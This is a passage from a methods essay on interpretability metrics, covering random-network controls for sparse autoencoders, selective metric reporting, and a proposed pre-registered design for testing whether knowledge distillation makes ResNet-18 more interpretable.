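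On measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct the activations, the trained and random models were also closer to each other than either was to the noise control. Two different kinds of metric therefore agreed, and a researcher who had not tested the random models could have taken this as evidence that the autoencoders had found what the language model learned.

A likely cause is that text has a simple structure that survives in a random network. Most words are absent from most passages, so one can describe a passage with a long list of numbers $z$ that are nearly all zero. Suppose a matrix $D$ turns this list into the model's input, $x = Dz$. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, the output is

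$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which depends on the same short list of active items. An autoencoder can then find features such as "vegetables" that the network never had to learn. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that random networks may even strengthen this structure, but they don't claim to know which effect dominates in real language models.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in the entropy of each feature's activations over different words. This entropy is low when a feature responds to only one or two words. In the trained models it increased in later layers, and some features that responded to many different words still had high interpretability scores. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few words, whatever the layer. The random models' scores were also relatively low for the smallest Pythia, so the control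 does not fail in every case. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried a different control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the language model trained, but set some parts of the autoencoder at random and prevented them from changing much or at all. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on four kinds of metric: reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding a concept with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing what the model says about a fact (0.73 against 0.72).

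The match is less striking in detail, because the close results for reconstruction and editing come from a version in which each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction of length one can meet this limit and still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6, so these two metrics respond to learning. The test for finding concepts hardly responded, and at one setting the frozen version matched the trained one at 0.70.

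They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the more realistic version, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

Researchers still use automated interpretability scores to compare networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for an architecture in which only a few neurons are active at a time, and 0.605 for a dense network with the same validation loss. The score can therefore distinguish between two trained networks. But rarely active neurons may be easier to describe regardless of what they have learned, so an untrained sparse network would be a more informative baseline than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

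None of this carries over directly to the distillation study, which compares two trained networks and has no untrained ResNet-18 as a control. Even if an untrained network already had many concept detectors, distillation would still have added 37. The control would mainly help readers judge the size of that gain, which is more impressive if training had added 50 detectors to an untrained network's count than if it had added 250.

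### Choosing which metrics to report

So far the agreement has come from the networks or the metrics, but researchers can also create it by choosing what to report. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and each of ten independent metrics rises or falls with equal probability. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely outcomes. Fewer than four metrics rise in $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ of them, so the probability that at least four rise is

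$$1 - \frac{176}{1024} \approx 0.83.$$

If each of ten metrics has an independent 50% chance of rising, a researcher who tries them all will be able to report four that rose, an apparently robust result, about 83% of the time. If the researcher names four metrics in advance, the probability that all of them rise is $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%.

| Metrics tried | Chance that at least four rise |
|---|---|
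| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 6 | 34% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

There is plenty of room for this, since Dembinsky and colleagues found 41 groups of metrics for explanations alone.

Naming the metrics in advance helps less if they are correlated. Suppose the ten metrics form two families of five, and all the metrics in a family rise or fall together. The chance that at least four metrics rise is then 75%, because this happens unless both families fall. If the four metrics named in advance all belong to one family, they have a 50% chance of rising together, eight times the chance for four independent metrics.

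Researchers can also choose the settings for each metric separately. If each metric has three possible settings and the treatment has no effect, a metric has a 7/8 chance of rising under at least one of them. The chance that four independent metrics each rise under at least one setting is then $(7/8)^4$, or about 59%, even if the researcher named the metrics in advance.

There is no evidence that Han and colleagues selected their results in this way. They took their measures from well-known earlier papers. But they used different distillation settings for DiffROAR than in the main comparison. They give no reason for the change and don't say whether they tried other settings or other metrics.

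### Small gains and selected pictures

Checking only whether metrics agree on direction also gives a negligible gain the same weight as a large one. In the five-band test, for example, distillation noticeably improved recall but barely improved the false positive rate, yet both would appear as improvements in a list of arrows or ticks.

More data makes this problem worse. Suppose two networks differ on some metric by an average of a hundredth of the metric's standard deviation across images, which is too little for anyone to notice in use. With 50,000 images, the standard error of that average is about 0.0045 standard deviations, so the measured difference will have the right sign almost 99% of the time. Four such metrics with independent errors would all have the right sign about 95% of the time, so they would reliably agree on a real difference that is too small to matter.

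Selecting favourable examples is especially easy with pictures because there is no fixed way to count a failure. Suppose the distilled network's gradients look better in a third of images, worse in a third and about the same in the rest. Among 60 images, about 20 will favour distillation, which is more than enough for a convincing figure. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a few hand-picked examples are not a reliable basis for comparison, and that developers who judge their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. Researchers can select favourable examples without intending to mislead, since it is natural to print the clearest ones.

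### Training towards a metric

When a researcher trains a network to raise one metric, agreement from closely related metrics loses most of its value as evidence of interpretability. Suppose two gradient metrics each measure interpretability plus the tidiness of the gradients, while the detector count measures interpretability plus something unrelated. Training raises one gradient metric by 10 points, 9 of which come from tidier gradients because tidiness is easier to improve than interpretability. The other gradient metric will also rise by 10 points, but the detector count will rise by only 1. The two gradient metrics may have tracked interpretability well among ordinary networks, but training has mostly increased gradient tidiness, which raises both of them and not the detector count.

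The experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret comes close to this case. They trained directly on the gradients that both measures use, and both measures improved, although they did not train on the pixel-removal test or on the appearance of the gradients. The shift $g(x)$ is the extreme version, since someone could add it to a finished network to get a high alignment score without changing any predictions.

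Knowledge distillation is less exposed to this problem because its loss contains no interpretability metric, but tuning can bring it back in a milder form. A researcher who tries twelve combinations of weight and temperature and keeps the one with the most detectors has optimised the detector count. They should expect some of the gain to disappear when they repeat the count on new training runs. A second metric is much less likely to have risen for the same reason if the researcher didn't use it for tuning and it shares little with the detector count.

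## How should a multi-metric check be designed and reported?

In the distillation studies, no network has both a detector count and a DiffROAR score, label smoothing has a score on only one metric, and nobody reported how much the scores vary between training runs. This section proposes a design that could close these gaps, though nobody has run it yet. It uses ResNet-18 students, as Han and colleagues did in their main comparison.

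### Choosing metrics by what they can rule out

A metric is worth adding if some rival explanation predicts that it will not improve. For distillation, the two most important rivals are that the scores only follow accuracy and that they only follow the smoothness of the input gradients. Four metrics can separate these from a real improvement:

- **Detector count without scenes.** This uses the activations of units and no gradients. Leaving out scenes matters because they supplied most of the gain in the main comparison.
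- **DiffROAR at k = 20%.** This uses input gradients, so it should rise if distillation only smooths them. A single small $k$ avoids averaging away failures among the top-ranked pixels.
- **Occlusion mass.** Researchers cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the predicted class's probability falls, which gives a saliency map without gradients. The score is the share of the map's relevance that lies inside the object's outline.
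- **A human prediction test.** Participants study some images together with the network's answers and occlusion maps. They then see new images without maps and choose which of two classes the network picked.

In the human test, a more accurate network is easier to predict, because someone who always names the correct class will be right about 71% of the time for a network with 71% accuracy. The new images should therefore include equal numbers that the network got right and wrong, so that this strategy scores 50% for every network. A second group sees the same images and answers but no maps, and the final score is how much better the group with maps predicts the network.

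The check could also test whether people can correct the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which doctors edited the concepts a network had found in knee X-rays, and its predictions improved significantly. Machines can replace people in such tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) gives the explanations to a student network, which uses them to predict the translation. This is an easy way to screen explanations, but it doesn't test whether a person understands them.

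Before measuring anything, the researchers publish the metrics, their settings and a decision rule. For example, a metric could count in favour of distillation if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above zero, and against it if the interval lies entirely below zero. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which does not show that there is no effect.

### Which networks to compare

Every metric should be computed on the same checkpoints (saved model weights). Czufarow and Babin reported two conflicting Grad-CAM scores for their undistilled ResNet-34. A single table with one row of scores per checkpoint would have made the conflict easy to see.

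Besides the scratch model and the distilled student, the design includes two networks matched on accuracy. One is a distilled student trained on a shorter schedule, so that it only reaches the scratch model's accuracy. The other is trained on ordinary labels, but for longer or on more varied images, until it reaches the distilled student's accuracy. Each kind of matching also changes something else, which is a reason to match in both directions. The remaining trained networks are one that uses label smoothing and one that uses ordinary labels with a penalty for large input gradients.

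The check has two negative controls. The first is a network with random weights, which should score badly on every metric. The second is an edge detector, whose maps contain no information about the networks and should score below the networks' own maps on DiffROAR and occlusion mass.

The three hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Network, compared with the scratch model | If distillation improves interpretability | If only accuracy drives the scores | If only gradient smoothness drives the scores |
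|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | All four metrics rise | All four rise | Only DiffROAR rises |
| Distilled, with the scratch model's accuracy | All four rise | No change | Only DiffROAR rises |
| Ordinary labels, with the distilled student's accuracy | No change | All four rise as much as for the distilled student | No change, unless its gradients are also smoother |
| Label-smoothed | No rise | All four rise slightly | DiffROAR follows the measured smoothness; no change in the others |
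| Gradient penalty | No prediction | All four fall slightly if accuracy falls | Only DiffROAR rises |
| Random weights | All four far lower | All four far lower | DiffROAR follows the measured smoothness; no prediction for the others |

The first row can't distinguish a real improvement from an effect of accuracy, and it is the only row for which Han and colleagues have results on any metric except the detector count. DiffROAR alone can't distinguish the three hypotheses in that row, since all predict that it rises. More than one hypothesis may be partly true. For example, if the accuracy-matched student kept half of the distilled student's gain, accuracy might well account for the other half.

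Label smoothing is a weaker control for knowledge distillation than it looks, because the two methods affect a model's confidence differently. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) found that on four text tasks, they mostly changed confidence in opposite directions. On ImageNet, both lowered confidence, but label smoothing lowered it far more. A difference between the two methods could therefore come from confidence instead of class similarity.

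Researchers could test the class-similarity explanation more directly with a shuffled teacher, whose probabilities for the wrong classes are randomly reassigned among those classes for each image. In the earlier example, the teacher assigned a picture of a BMW probabilities of 0.696 for BMW, 0.256 for garbage truck and 0.048 for carrot. Shuffling might swap the truck and carrot values. The target would be as soft as before but would no longer reflect which classes are similar. If students of the shuffled teacher gain as many detectors as ordinary distilled students, class similarity is not the cause.

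### Testing a metric before trusting it

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, propose a test for metrics that they call diagnosticity. If $u$ is a more faithful explanation than $v$, the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the probability that $F$ agrees:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two real explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired an explanation from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with one that gives every word a random score. The random explanation ignores the model, so the other is very likely more faithful. They built 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text collections and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN).

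| Metric | What it uses | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Average runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability when the top words are removed | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when only the top words are kept | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
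| Correlation | The same as words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words that must go before the answer changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Even the best metric gave the random explanation an equal or better score in almost a quarter of the pairs. The last metric's score is far below the 50% expected by chance because removing one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs are tied, and a tie counts as a failure.

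If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is ordered wrongly, the estimate can be off by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a perfect metric would score only 90%. Random scores are also an easy comparison. For images, a harder test would pair each network's map with an edge map of the same picture, or with the map from a copy of the network with random weights. A metric that can't distinguish the two maps in a pair doesn't belong in the check, even if its results favour distillation.

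Another test does not assume which explanation is better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduce MetaQuantus, which disturbs the image or the network's weights and checks how a metric's scores change. The scores should barely change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the prediction the same, and should get worse after a disruptive one, which changes the prediction. For example, they multiply every weight by random noise centred on 1, with a spread setting of 0.001 for the minor disturbance and 2.0 for the disruptive one.

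The evaluation produces four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a statistical test of whether scores have similar distributions before and after a disturbance, one for minor disturbances and one for disruptive ones. The third is how often a saliency method keeps its rank after a minor disturbance, and the fourth is how often a disruptive disturbance lowers the score. The table gives the third and fourth numbers for ImageNet. Each has one value for disturbed images and one for disturbed weights, with the lower value listed first.

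| Metric | Rank kept after a minor disturbance | Score falls after a disruptive one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Pointing game | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.20 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.57 |

Hedström and colleagues ranked three saliency methods in this experiment, so each method would have a one-in-three chance of keeping its rank if the order were random. After noise too small to change a prediction, the rankings from faithfulness correlation were about as consistent as random ones. Rankings from the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, hardly changed after minor noise, but its scores seldom fell even after disruptive noise.

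Czufarow and Babin used relevance mass accuracy as one of their scores, and the proposed design would also use it to score occlusion maps. In one of the two tests, a disruptive disturbance lowered this score for only 36% of the maps. Hedström and colleagues think large objects are the cause, since even a poor map can score well when the object nearly fills the picture. The design should therefore use images with small objects, or subtract the score that an evenly spread map would get, and then repeat the MetaQuantus test with that change.

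MetaQuantus averages its four scores into one, which can mislead. A metric that always returned the same value would pass both checks for minor noise and fail both for disruptive noise, so it would score about 0.5. The pointing game scored 0.48 in one of the two tests. Researchers should look at the four scores separately. Even a reliable metric may not measure what it is supposed to, as Hedström and colleagues point out.

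### Analysing the results

The training runs should be paired. In each run, every training method starts from the same random weights and uses the images in the same order, and the analysis uses the differences between methods within each run. Suppose the distilled student has 41, 22, 35, 52 and 30 more detectors than the scratch model in five runs. The mean difference is 36, the standard deviation is 11.3, and the 95% interval from the usual $t$ formula is $36 \pm 14$, or 22 to 50. With only the first three runs, the mean would be 33 and the interval 9 to 57.

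The effect size to report, along with its interval, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the scratch model's scores across runs. This puts all four metrics on one scale. Adding more test images makes each network's score more precise, but it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result.

Correlating the metrics across networks checks for shared error. The design has seven kinds of trained network, so ten runs of each would give 70 networks, each also with a measured accuracy and gradient smoothness. If the detector count and occlusion mass reflect a common property, they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with accuracy, which is Campbell and Fiske's requirement. Differences between runs of the same method give a fairly precise estimate, with an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.4. Differences between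 methods give only seven averages, so the interval for the same correlation would be −0.5 to 0.9.

Some settings, such as the IoU cut-off, have no single right value. For such cases, researchers can use a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in 2016. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought it to machine learning and found that claims about which optimiser is best depended heavily on the learning rate. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses it to counter "fairness hacking", which is similar to choosing an interpretability metric because it gives a favourable result.

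For the detector count, three activation thresholds, three IoU cut-offs, three sets of labelled images and the choice to include or exclude scenes make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Researchers can display the results in a specification curve, introduced by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, which plots the estimates in order of size and shows the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) puts a grid under each curve that marks which option each analysis used for the three most decisive choices. If all the small gains came from combinations without scenes, a reader would see it immediately. The plots become unwieldy as the number of choices grows, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed six figures to show 960 combinations.

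Gains in 50 of the curve's 54 combinations are weaker evidence than they look, because all 54 use the same networks and one lucky set of training runs could raise them together. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an estimate-centric reading of such an analysis from a specification-centric one and reports that scholars tend to prefer the specification-centric reading. For the detector count, that reading means asking which choices change the result.

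A test of the whole curve is still possible. If distillation had no effect, the labels "scratch" and "distilled" would be interchangeable within each pair. The researchers can swap them in every combination of pairs and recompute the median of the curve each time. Ten pairs allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so if the real median is the highest, the one-sided p-value is about 0.001. With three runs, as in the main comparison of Han and colleagues, there are only eight combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.125 and the test can't reach the usual 5% level.

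### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Here is how the distillation design might answer it:

| Item | What to state | In the distillation design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | ResNet-18 and its training; the predicted class's logit for gradients and its probability for occlusion |
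| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how maps are processed | Pixels or patches; whether values are absolute, clipped or smoothed |
| 3 | The baseline or reference | None for the plain gradient; the colour of the covering patch for occlusion |
| 4 | What "absent" means | Pixels set to zero for DiffROAR; a covered patch for occlusion |
| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | Size and spacing of the patches |
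| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has | Whether the scores add up to the change in the output |
| 7 | Approximation and randomness | Number of runs, random seeds and intervals |
| 8 | A sanity check | Maps from the network with random weights |
| 9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric | DiffROAR, and how much the maps change under slight noise |
| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Gradients highlighting places where the object appears only in other images |

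A study should state whether its attribution maps explain the logits or the probabilities, which is easy to overlook. Logit gradients can change while the probabilities stay the same, so readers otherwise can't be sure what a map explains.

The checklist doesn't cover network dissection, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a separate field. A study that counts detectors should also report the layer, the thresholds, the labelled images, whether IoU is pooled over images, and the definition of "unique". It should list every metric and setting the researchers tried, including those whose results went against their claim.

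### What to claim

Suppose all four metrics favour the distilled student, even when its accuracy only matches the scratch model's, and the ordinary network with raised accuracy shows no similar gain. The researchers can then say that distillation at this weight and temperature makes ResNet-18 more interpretable in the four senses they measured. They would need new evidence to extend the claim to other networks. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Predicting the four results for MobileNet before measuring them would be a good test of whether the claim is predictive.

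If the gains disappear once accuracy is matched, the claim should be that distilled networks score higher because they are more accurate, even if four metrics showed the gains.

Partial agreement supports a narrower claim. If the detector count and DiffROAR rise while the other two metrics are inconclusive, the researchers can report more concept detectors and more informative gradients, and add that they found no clear benefit to people. They should not settle the question by counting how many metrics agree, because some of the metrics may share a source of error.

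Two metrics conflict when one's interval lies above zero and the other's lies below. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for ordinary causes before calling a disagreement between explanation methods substantive: the methods may explain different outputs or work at different levels of detail, they may use different baselines or meanings of "absent", or their approximation errors may be large. If the conflict remains, both results belong in the summary, because averaging them into one score would hide the disagreement.

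### What the check costs

DiffROAR needs the most compute of the automatic metrics. Scoring one network at one value of $k$ requires training two more, so 70 networks would need 140 extra training runs. Limiting DiffROAR to the scratch model, the distilled student and the two accuracy-matched networks reduces this to 80. That is still a lot on the full ImageNet, so running the whole design on 100 of its classes would be more realistic. Moving only DiffROAR to a smaller data set would take even less compute, but the metrics would then no longer score the same checkpoints.

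Metrics that delete pixels without retraining need only a few runs of the network per image. But the network was not trained on such damaged images, a problem that retraining avoids.

The human test has four groups of participants, one with maps and one without for each of two networks. If about 60% of answers are right and the answers are independent, detecting a 10-point difference in how much the maps help takes about 750 answers per group, or 3,000 in all (with 80% power at the 5% level). A 5-point difference takes four times as many. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the test needs more answers than these estimates. It should also cover several training runs, because a result from a single run could reflect a quirk of that network.

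A small team could reasonably start by measuring detector count and occlusion mass on the scratch model, the distilled student and the two accuracy-matched networks. If the gain disappears when accuracy is matched, the human study is unnecessary. If the gain remains, the money is better spent on the human study than on more automatic metrics.

### One verdict or several properties

It remains an open question whether the study should end in a single verdict on interpretability. A verdict helps someone who has to choose a training method, and a long list of properties gives authors more room to emphasise the flattering ones. But a verdict requires weighting the properties, and nobody has a good basis for choosing the weights, because people need different properties for different purposes. Someone checking whether a network relies on the right object needs good saliency maps, while someone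 studying its units needs clear detectors.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that distillation studies should identify which of the teacher's capabilities matter for the intended use, measure whether the student keeps them, and justify any losses. The same approach suits interpretability. Czufarow and Babin warn that a distilled network can still look well localised on coarse maps after its fine-grained maps have drifted, which reporting only one level of detail would hide.

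By default, it is better to report each property separately, under its own name. Naming one main metric in advance gives researchers less room to emphasize whichever result looks best. The word "interpretable" is best kept for cases where the human test also shows a benefit.
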